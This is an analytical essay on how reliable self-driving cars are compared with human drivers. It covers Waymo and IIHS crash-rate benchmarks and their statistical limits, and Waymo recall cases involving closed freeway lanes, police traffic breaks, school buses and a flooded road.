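How reliable a self-driving car needs to be depends partly on how well people drive, and by one measure, deaths per mile, they drive extremely well. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives a projected rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, or one per 91 million miles. The rate was 1.38 in 2021, and the projection for the first three months of 2026 is 0.99.

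In *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), Alyssa Vance, posting as alyssavance, converted a similar figure into nines. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, one death per 91 million miles is about one per nine billion decisions, or roughly ten nines (the post gives eleven by mistake). The best AI models reached about 99.9% on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. The test has only 10,000 images, some ambiguous, so it couldn't have measured much higher reliability. Vance concluded that researchers were measuring average performance while self-driving cars had to match the human worst case, and that each extra nine typically takes another unit of engineering effort.

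Commenters objected that a driver doesn't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because another decision can correct most mistakes. On this view, the ten nines describe the driver and the safeguards together. Suppose a driver makes one mistake per mile, and there are four safeguards: the driver notices, other drivers make room, the road has a wide shoulder, and the car protects the people inside. If each safeguard prevents 99% of the remaining deaths, there is one death per 100 million miles, although no part of the system is more than 99% reliable. This holds only if the safeguards fail independently, which they don't always do. Fog, for example, can hide a danger from the driver and other drivers at once.

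So engineers who built the roads and cars deserve some of the credit for the nines, as another commenter pointed out. A robotaxi benefits from the same shoulders and airbags. But people designed these safeguards around human mistakes, so they may work less well for a machine that makes different mistakes.

The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. One commenter wanted driverless cars to match an alert driver, which is a much higher standard. Another replied that the right comparison would be the average driver if robots replaced every driver, and the average taxi driver if they replaced taxis. "As safe as a human" can mean any of these, and their failure rates may differ by more than a factor of ten.

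Whatever the standard, deaths are too rare to measure quickly. A fleet would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe as the 2025 average. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rate can be measured sooner.

A third objection is that a driver who sees something strange ahead can slow down without understanding it. Suppose the car with a 98% ceiling could recognize 99% of the situations it can't handle and stop safely each time. It would still complete at most 98% of its trips alone, but serious mistakes would fall from 2% of trips to 0.02%. Remote helpers could get most of the stopped cars moving again. The car would add two nines of safety while still lacking the ability to handle those situations. This doesn't work everywhere, since stopping on a freeway can be dangerous. The car also has to detect when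 it can't handle a situation, which is difficult.

For a coding agent, the comparison with people also depends on speed. Patel mentioned a figure of one mistake every seven years for human drivers and observed that a coding agent with the same error rate for the same amount of work would make a mistake much sooner in calendar time. An agent that works 40 times as fast as a person does seven years of work in about nine weeks.

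### Telling the two views apart

Four kinds of evidence could show whether a system needs more of the same ability or a different one.

| Evidence | More of the same ability | A missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate as the system improves | Keeps falling, perhaps after a pause | Levels off for good |
| Where failures occur | Scattered, and often gone on a second attempt | Bunched in unfamiliar situations, and repeated on every attempt |
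| Effect of a repair | Carries over to related situations | Fixes only the situation the engineers worked on |
| Effect of a more general model | No more help than a better specialized one | Large gains in unfamiliar situations |

Reliability shows little sign of leveling off so far, but most measurements are at success rates too low to reveal a ceiling. METR originally found that the 50% and 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. Ord points out that if horizons at every success rate grow together, the failure rate must be falling by the same factor throughout the task, as the same-ability view predicts. But a 98% ceiling would barely affect the progress of a system that succeeds 80% of the time. Even a real plateau could come from mislabeled test questions or cameras that can't see in glare, rather than from a missing ability.

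The second test is to give a system the same task several times. On this test, GPT-5's failures on METR's two-hour tasks were clearly bunched, since it failed many of them every time. But repeated failure doesn't prove that an ability is missing. Of three public METR tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 never completed, its successor, Opus 4.6, completed one every time, another 83% of the time and the third never. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks. Three tasks are very few, but they show that a new model may reliably complete a task its predecessor always failed. Proponents of the missing-ability view would have to predict which tasks will remain impossible.

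Bunching also affects how much a second attempt helps. If a coding agent fails on a random 1% of attempts and a good test catches each failure, a second attempt cuts the failure rate to 0.01%. If it fails on the same 1% of tasks every time, the rate stays at 1%. A car can't retry after a crash, but engineers can replay the scene in a simulator with small changes and count how often the car fails.

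Simulators can help with the third test too. After engineers fix a car's behavior at one kind of roadwork, they can try it at roadwork with different cones, signs and lane layouts that they didn't use for the fix. If the fix works there too, the car has learned something about roadwork. If they have to patch each layout separately, the car is closer to the memorizing machine Marcus describes, and each nine will take more work than the last, as in the long-tail example. Engineers can't tell which is happening from a company's total failure rate, because it would fall in both cases.

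Patel's main objection to Karpathy concerns the fourth test. He suggested that self-driving took so long because engineers had to build reliable perception and some common sense from scratch. He argued that language models, including those that also take images, now come with much of this, so a car could recognize that someone is waving it down the road without special training. On that account, the nines came slowly because AI lacked an ability it has since acquired. Karpathy agreed that these models have more general intelligence but wasn't sure how much they provide without extra engineering, since they still make many mistakes and have gaps that engineers need to fill.

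Researchers could test which view is right by comparing a general model with a specialized one that drives equally well on ordinary roads. If the general model failed much less often in situations absent from both models' training data, that would be good evidence that the specialized one lacked some ability. It wouldn't show that driving needs general intelligence, because engineers might still find a narrower way to supply the missing ability.

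## How safely driverless cars drive, and under what conditions

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles without anyone at the wheel for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. The company's safety page covers 271.3 million such miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts every crash, regardless of fault, and compares the totals with those of average drivers in the same places.

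| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

At the benchmark rate, average drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over this distance, while Waymo's cars had about 183. Average drivers would also have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars had three. Waymo is therefore about 0.75 nines better than people at avoiding injury crashes and 1.3 nines better at avoiding serious ones. Three crashes is a small sample, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The count may also rise, because Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it gets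 the report.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo described the basic method in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023). They start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where the robotaxis operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because nearly all of Waymo's driverless miles are on ordinary streets.

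They then count the vehicles involved in crashes instead of the crashes themselves. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet's records include only its own miles, not those of the cars it collides with, so the fair comparison is with the human rate per vehicle. Police-reported crashes in the US involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

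Waymo next raises the human injury-crash rate to account for crashes that drivers don't report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Robotaxi companies, by contrast, must report any crash with an alleged injury to NHTSA. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% estimate is national and may be wrong for particular cities, but Waymo doesn't apply the correction to airbag crashes, and the reduction there is also 82%.

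The last step adjusts for location, using a method from *Dynamic Benchmarks*. Robotaxis spend much of their time in busy districts, where people crash more often than in the rest of the city. If Waymo drove 80% of its miles downtown, where people have four crashes per million miles, and 20% in suburbs, where they have one, the benchmark would be 3.4 crashes per million miles. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for the time of day, because the mileage estimates are annual averages.

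These choices greatly affect the results for individual cities. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%, compared with 71%) because the benchmark is higher there, although its cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile than in Phoenix.

### The insurance institute's study

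A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, deals with under-reporting differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents, then dropped cases such as scrapes in parking garages and crashes with a person driving, which left 736.

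The three researchers read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two had to agree, and all three discussed the cases where they didn't. They judged 78% of the crashes too minor to report. They kept doubtful cases in the count, which if anything makes the robotaxis look worse.

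Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of the remaining crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, again excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

IIHS calculated a human injury rate of 1.49 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 3.77 that Waymo uses. IIHS didn't add unreported crashes to the human total, and it averaged over whole urban areas instead of giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives. Even if all of Waymo's injury crashes, however minor, are compared with the lower human figure, Waymo's rate is about 55% lower. Waymo has a lower injury rate on these streets under either benchmark, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which one is used.

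Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers'. That figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so it means very little. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. In Waymo's data, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than people do. Other drivers ran into Waymo cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. They judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear,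 and better software can probably prevent only some of them, since the other driver often fails to stop.

### Reasons for caution

Waymo's figures combine crashes from many versions of its software, so they don't directly show how safe the current version is. The company replies that most of the miles are recent, and that smaller samples would make the results less certain. Comparing its successive updates gives some idea of whether safety has changed. The table combines the latest data with Waymo's December 2025 update and its March update (Waymo, 2026).

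| Data up to | Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer serious or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170 million | 82% | 92% |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 82% | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 82% | 95% |

If the injury crash rate had doubled between March and June, the overall reduction would have dropped to about 79%. It stayed at 82%, so an increase that large is unlikely. But a new fault that affected only one rare situation could easily go unnoticed.

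Waymo's staff produced the benchmarks and comparisons, though journals have reviewed their main papers and anyone can download the data. The IIHS study is a useful check because its researchers classified the crashes themselves, but it isn't fully independent because Waymo supplied the mileage and crash descriptions. The researchers' classification is also subjective, and the study is a preprint that no journal has yet reviewed.

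Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least one person. Injury crashes are therefore a somewhat unfair measure of driving skill, since fewer people could get hurt in the Waymo cars. But the empty cars don't explain most of the gap in injury crashes, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

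Waymo's cars are also newer than most. The company reports a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving 2018 to 2021 models. So the safety features of newer cars seem to explain little of the difference.

Researchers can't easily take drunk, tired or distracted drivers out of the benchmark, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Teoh and colleagues' data therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. They also say that crashing less often than people doesn't by itself make a robotaxi service safe. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in the institute's announcement of the study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

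### What the mileage shows about deaths

Even 271 million miles may not be enough to compare deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was at least as safe as people. If a fleet's death rate per mile is r, then

chance of no deaths in m miles = exp(−r × m)

They set this chance at 5% and used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gave about 275 million miles without a death. At the slightly higher 2025 rate, the distance is about 272 million miles, almost exactly what Waymo had driven by June 2026.

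But people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. The news article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one death in the reports from June 2025 to May 2026. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road. An oncoming car then hit the motorcyclist and drove away. On this account the Waymo car didn't cause the crash, but the crash still counts in a comparison that ignores fault. The two sources leave out January to May 2025, so there may have been more fatal crashes.

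A fleet with one death would need about 431 million miles to pass the same test. A fleet of average human drivers would have about a 20% chance of at most one death in 271 million miles, so the comparison with the national rate is inconclusive.

The IIHS data offer a closer comparison than the national rate, which covers rural roads and freeways and counts deaths, while Waymo's figures count its vehicles in crashes. In the same urban areas, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million vehicle miles, or about six over Waymo's total distance. Waymo had three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless some police reports are missing. If one was fatal, an average human fleet would have about a 2% chance of doing as well, and if all three were, the chance would be 15%.

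The evidence on deaths therefore leans in Waymo's favor, but how far depends on one or two crashes. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result and doesn't report fatal crashes separately. For a later comparison, its researchers have prepared benchmarks for the 50 most populous US urban areas in Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues' *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*.

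Researchers can also use simulation to study fatal crashes without waiting for more to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one driver at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only crashes that people cause, and a driverless car might also cause crashes that a person wouldn't.

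### Where the cars drive and who helps them

Waymo's record comes from mapped areas that the company expands in stages. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that in September 2026 Waymo had over 4,000 robotaxis in 15 US cities. The safety comparison covers only five metropolitan areas, because Waymo hasn't driven far enough in the others. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, gives human crash rates for freeways, but Waymo stopped offering driverless freeway rides before it had driven enough freeway miles to use them.

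None of the five areas gets much snow, so the data can't show how the cars handle it. The roads also have lower speed limits than average. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. IIHS removed freeways from the human data but couldn't match the remaining streets by speed limit. Crashes at low speeds tend to be less severe, so part of the reduction in injuries may come from the slower streets.

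Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and calls the difference unexpected. It doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo's cars are more likely to crash in the dark, because they may do more of their driving at night. Per million miles driven, day and night combined, Waymo had about 0.5 crashes in the dark and human drivers had about 1.1.

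Remote assistance is the least documented of these conditions. Waymo says remote assistance has helped the service expand safely, and an outside auditor found that the program follows the industry's best practices. But Waymo doesn't report on its safety page how often the cars ask for help, how long the helpers take or how many helpers there are. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate the minutes of human help per thousand miles or tell whether that rate is falling.

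The federal crash reports can't show how much a person contributed before a crash, because they don't distinguish between advising a car and steering it from a distance. Teoh and colleagues found that the reports listed no operator for Waymo's driverless cars, although Waymo uses remote assistance. The reports listed a remote operator or assistant for all the driverless cars of Cruise, a former competitor owned by General Motors.

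### Tesla's robotaxis and driver assistance

Tesla began a robotaxi pilot in Austin in June 2025, three months after Waymo opened its service there. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports that Waymo combined cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla relied on cameras alone. At first Tesla also kept a safety employee in the passenger seat, and remote staff could watch the cars and intervene. An early Tesla trip without a crash was therefore evidence about the software and its human supervisors together.

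Nobody outside Tesla can use the federal reports to calculate a Tesla crash rate comparable to Waymo's, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Ten crashes would be a very good record over 100 million miles but a very bad one over 100,000. In December 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that Waymo was the only company they knew of that had released both crash and mileage data in enough detail. They work for Waymo, but Teoh and colleagues say much the same about the industry.

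Researchers can still compare what share of crashes each type makes up without knowing the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports on driverless cars. If rear-end collisions make up a larger share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars may have more rear-end collisions per mile or fewer crashes of other types. The method can suggest what a company should work on, but it can't show whose cars are safer.

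Tesla's supervised driver assistance has covered far more roads than its robotaxis, but a low crash rate under supervision could mean that the software drives well or that drivers step in quickly. The number of miles between takeovers, which METR used to measure Tesla's slow improvement, is a better measure of the software. It can still be misleading, because some drivers take over when they don't need to and others turn the system off before a difficult stretch. Neither measure shows what would happen if nobody were watching, so Tesla's record doesn't establish whether cameras are enough for driverless cars.

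### A better average on a specified task

Waymo's cars carry passengers across cities without a driver and have far fewer injury crashes than average drivers. The strong version of the threshold claim is that no system can carry passengers this way until it matches the average adult in reading and reasoning. If Waymo's software doesn't match the average adult in those abilities, the claim is wrong, at least for mapped city streets with little snow.

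A defender can reply that the remote helpers supply the missing general intelligence, but this explains completed trips better than avoided crashes. When another car runs a red light, the robotaxi may have only a second or two to brake, which is too little time for a remote helper to study the scene and answer a question. The software therefore probably accounts for most of the 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections. The helpers may be largely responsible for completing trips that would otherwise have ended with a stopped car, but crash statistics don't count a stopped car as a failure.

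The crash data also don't show a level of ability at which cars suddenly became able to drive. Teoh and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the crash rate of Google's test cars 64% below people's in 2017 and that of Waymo's driverless cars 55% below in 2024, compared with 68% in their own study. The studies used different methods, so the differences between these figures mean little. The task also got harder over the same period. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo first tested in parts of San Francisco where people crashed less than the county average, and that after its commercial launch it drove where the human crash rate was over 30% above that average. An operator can use better software to drive on harder streets instead of reducing crashes, so the software can improve a lot while the crash rate stays flat.

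Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenges people face, because their crash rates are so low. This is convincing for dangers the cars meet regularly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, but less so for rare ones. If an unusual situation occurs once every 100,000 miles, Waymo's cars would have met it about 2,700 times by June 2026. Even if someone got hurt in one of every 100 encounters, that would account for only 27 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and Waymo could still report 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Mistakes around construction zones, school buses and police signals are even harder to find in these averages, because many don't cause a crash.

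## The situations driverless cars still get wrong

A carmaker that finds a safety defect has to tell NHTSA what went wrong and how it will fix it. Waymo owns all its driverless cars, so it carries out a recall by updating their software or changing where they may drive. Its recall filings are its own account, but they often explain why the cars made a mistake, which crash statistics don't show.

### Closed freeway lanes

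Waymo began selling freeway rides in November 2025. Over the following year, its cars drove into closed lanes or freeway construction zones at least 24 times. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later events from Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

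| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software under a recall of 3,871 cars |
| 29 July | Freeway rides start again, first in Phoenix |
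| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 to 18 November | News of the order breaks and Waymo halts driverless freeway trips nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall of all 4,488 of its driverless cars |

In Phoenix, the driver had to read a sign and understand that the ramp was closed. Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could have kept its cars away by marking the closures on the cars' maps, without improving the driving software.

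The Bay Area closures were harder. A driver there had to understand that a row of cones closes the whole lane behind it, even where a car would fit between two of them. Waymo said its software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognize the zone is a perception error, but the software could have weighed the hazards wrongly even if the car had detected every cone. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, who was riding through a construction zone that month. "There were lights going on. Police in the distance, and it sped up," he said. The police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighborhood.

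The June software addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote helpers more ways to assist a car that had entered a construction zone. The company says it began returning to freeways on 25 June. The press didn't report that passengers were back until a month later, possibly because the cars drove without them at first.

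According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eleven more times that autumn despite the repair, including on 5 November, when three drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's order has no end date. To get its permission back, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

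### How many closures the cars got right

Eleven mistakes in 40 days could be a bad record or a very good one, depending on how many closures the cars met. Neither Waymo's June filing nor the reports on the November recall give that number. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, which comes to about 2.9 million between 1 October and 9 November. If one trip in ten used a freeway, and one freeway trip in 100 met a closed lane, the cars met about 2,900 closures and made a mistake at one in 260. If one freeway trip in 20 met a closed lane, the rate was one in 1,300. These shares are guesses, but the cars may have handled well over 99% of closures correctly.

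That might still not be good enough. A person who drove into one closed lane in every 260 would endanger road workers, though no one seems to have measured how often human drivers do this. Outsiders also can't tell whether the June repair reduced the error rate. Waymo's filing lists 13 entries into closed lanes in the 38 days to 18 May, close to the autumn figure of 11 in 40 days. But by autumn the fleet was bigger and its freeway service had reached Austin, which wasn't among the four areas where Waymo stopped freeway rides in May. If the cars drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, they made mistakes less than half as often per mile.

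The entries also came in bunches. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, as did all seven in the Bay Area, and the November incidents include two groups of three. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a layout that confuses one car will probably confuse the next. Human drivers vary more, and if one misreads a closure, the driver behind usually won't. The 24 entries may therefore come from far fewer separate mistakes. But bunching also increases the danger, because a road crew may have to deal with several cars in one night.

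### A traffic break and a hand signal

California's order also cited a car that tried to pass a police traffic break, in which one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The California Highway Patrol was using one to clear debris from Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a video that Freedom Bunker describes, the Waymo passes the waiting cars at speed and then tries to overtake the police. It briefly used the shoulder, and it stayed back only after several officers blocked it with their cars.

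To handle this correctly, a driver has to work out what the police want, since there are no cones or signs and the road beyond the patrol cars is empty. The turn signal suggests that the software had detected the patrol cars and treated them as slow vehicles to overtake. If so, it perceived the cars but failed to infer the officers' intentions. The car didn't necessarily need to understand the officers' purpose, though, because a rule such as "never pass a patrol car that has its lights on and is weaving across lanes" would also have been enough.

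Waymo's June software had improved how its cars responded to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The officers on Interstate 280 were clearing debris, so the improvement may not have applied. An experienced driver who learns to defer to police at roadworks will do so elsewhere without being taught again.

When Hogan moved to California, he had never heard of a traffic break. His first one confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because an officer who swerves in front of him with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. He argues that driving is as much about social behavior as about rules, and he expects Waymo to solve such situations one at a time as its cars meet them, just as people did. But he handled his first traffic break correctly, which counts against the claim that people learned these situations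 one at a time. He did have years of other experience with police, though, and a machine might be able to learn the same lesson from enough varied examples of police behavior.

A crash on 8 May 2026 involved a different kind of failure, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes from Waymo's filing. Officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection, and a Waymo car stopped when one of them signaled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

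The car's perception and its knowledge of the rule were good enough for it to stop at first. It failed when the officer disappeared from view, which looks like a failure of memory, because the car needed to keep treating the order as binding until an officer changed it. The missing ability may be narrow, even though young children know that a person still exists after a truck passes in front of them. Engineers could fix this particular fault quite simply, by having the software store the officer's last instruction until it detects a new one or confirms that the officer has left.

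Waymo recalled the same 4,488 cars for this fault on 19 November. It had finished the software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A few weeks is too short to tell whether the repair works, because few intersections have an officer directing traffic and trucks rarely block a car's view of the officer.

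### School buses

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane road with no median. The bus signals drivers to stop with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for school buses and then driving on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path. The cars evidently detected the bus and applied the rule about stopping, but wrongly predicted that the driver wanted to move while the bus was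 waiting for children.

Waymo says the fault first appeared with the August release, although the features for priority vehicles were older. So the cars had previously been able to wait for a bus, and a change meant to improve their predictions made them worse at it. If a single level of ability determined how well a car drives, an update that raised that level should not have made the car worse in any situation.

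Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses. But violations continued, and on 19 December a Waymo car in Austin drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that on 25 March 2026 another passed an Austin school bus that was loading and unloading students. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete.

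The repair didn't necessarily make things worse, because the periods before and after it differ in length. The fault existed for only about two months before the repair, whereas NHTSA had nearly a year of later driving to draw on. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency also hasn't published the total number of incidents. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the following 12, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had dropped by three-quarters.

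At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote helper. The helper wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The software had referred the decision to a person, as engineers intend in uncertain cases, and the person made the mistake despite having general intelligence. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's service is highly automated but has many "human components behind the scenes". Mistakes by such a car may come from those people, or from how much they can see and how long they have to answer.

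Waymo says its cars have received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and violations that nobody records don't lead to citations. Waymo may have needed several attempts to fix the problem.

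School buses are the only case with figures for human drivers. Education Week (2026) cites a survey-based estimate, from an association of state school-transport directors, that drivers illegally pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or about 80,000 miles per violation. At that rate, average drivers would have illegally passed about 270 stopped school buses over the 21 million miles that Waymo had driven in Austin by June 2026. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars when the company announced the recall, and reports since then describe only a handful more there.

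The comparison is rough, because the district's cameras miss some violations and Waymo does much of its driving when no school buses are out. But the gap is more than tenfold, so Waymo's cars may well pass school buses less often than people do. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district recorded thousands of violations in the 2025–26 school year and that officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, though these are totals rather than rates. People who pass a school bus are probably often distracted or in a hurry, and most of them know what the bus is doing. A regulator concerned with children's safety should care mainly about the rate of violations, but the reason for them matters more when judging whether the cars lack an ability.

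### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. The software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but the car slowed and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

The car had therefore detected the danger, at least roughly, but responded wrongly. The software may have been weighing the flood against the risk of stopping on a fast road, where the car behind may not stop in time. Human drivers face the same choice, and some do drive into floods. But a driver who knows that moving water can carry a car away will usually stop despite the risk.

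Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely, using weather controls and map changes. This reduces the danger but doesn't make the software better at judging water, and it depends on predicting where floods will occur. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests that the restrictions of 20 April weren't wide enough.

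### More examples or a missing ability

The table sets out what each situation required and how the repairs stood at the end of November 2026.

| Situation | What the driver had to grasp | Likely failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed freeway lanes | Cones and signs close the whole lane | Perception, or the weighing of dangers | Didn't hold |
| Traffic break | The police want everyone to stay behind them | Inference about intentions | None yet |
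| Hand signal | An order to stop lasts until an officer changes it | Memory | Too recent to judge |
| School buses | The bus is waiting for children | Inference about intentions | Violations continued, but no citations since March |
| Flooded road | Water that may be too deep is a reason to stop | Weighing of dangers | Limits on where and when cars drive |

More data and engineering will close these gaps if the same-ability view is right, but engineers will keep finding new ones if the missing-ability view is right.

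Closed freeway lanes are the best evidence for the missing-ability view. Waymo had a month to work on the problem while its cars stayed off freeways, and it changed how the software recognizes construction zones and how much weight it gives them. A few months later, the cars made the same type of mistake. If they had learned what a closure means, they should have been able to handle new arrangements of cones. Scarce training data also explains these mistakes less well than it explains those at traffic breaks, because roadworks are common on freeways and Waymo had tested on freeways for years before it sold rides there.

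Even so, the software may have learned closures quite well and failed only at unusual ones. If thousands of cars drive every day and handle 99.9% of closures correctly, they will still enter some, and only the failures become public. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know what the autumn closures looked like. Failures at layouts much like those of 18 May would mean the repair was poor. If every layout was new and strange, either view could be right, and researchers would also need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly.

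The lack of injuries on freeways is only weakly reassuring. Waymo reported no collisions in its eleven autumn incidents, but if one in five such incidents led to a crash, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in eleven. The result does fit the rest of Waymo's record, which shows that its cars are very good at avoiding collisions. That skill limits the harm when a car misunderstands a scene. But the car has still misunderstood the scene, and the skill can't be relied on if a worker steps out from behind a truck in a lane that the crew believes to be empty.

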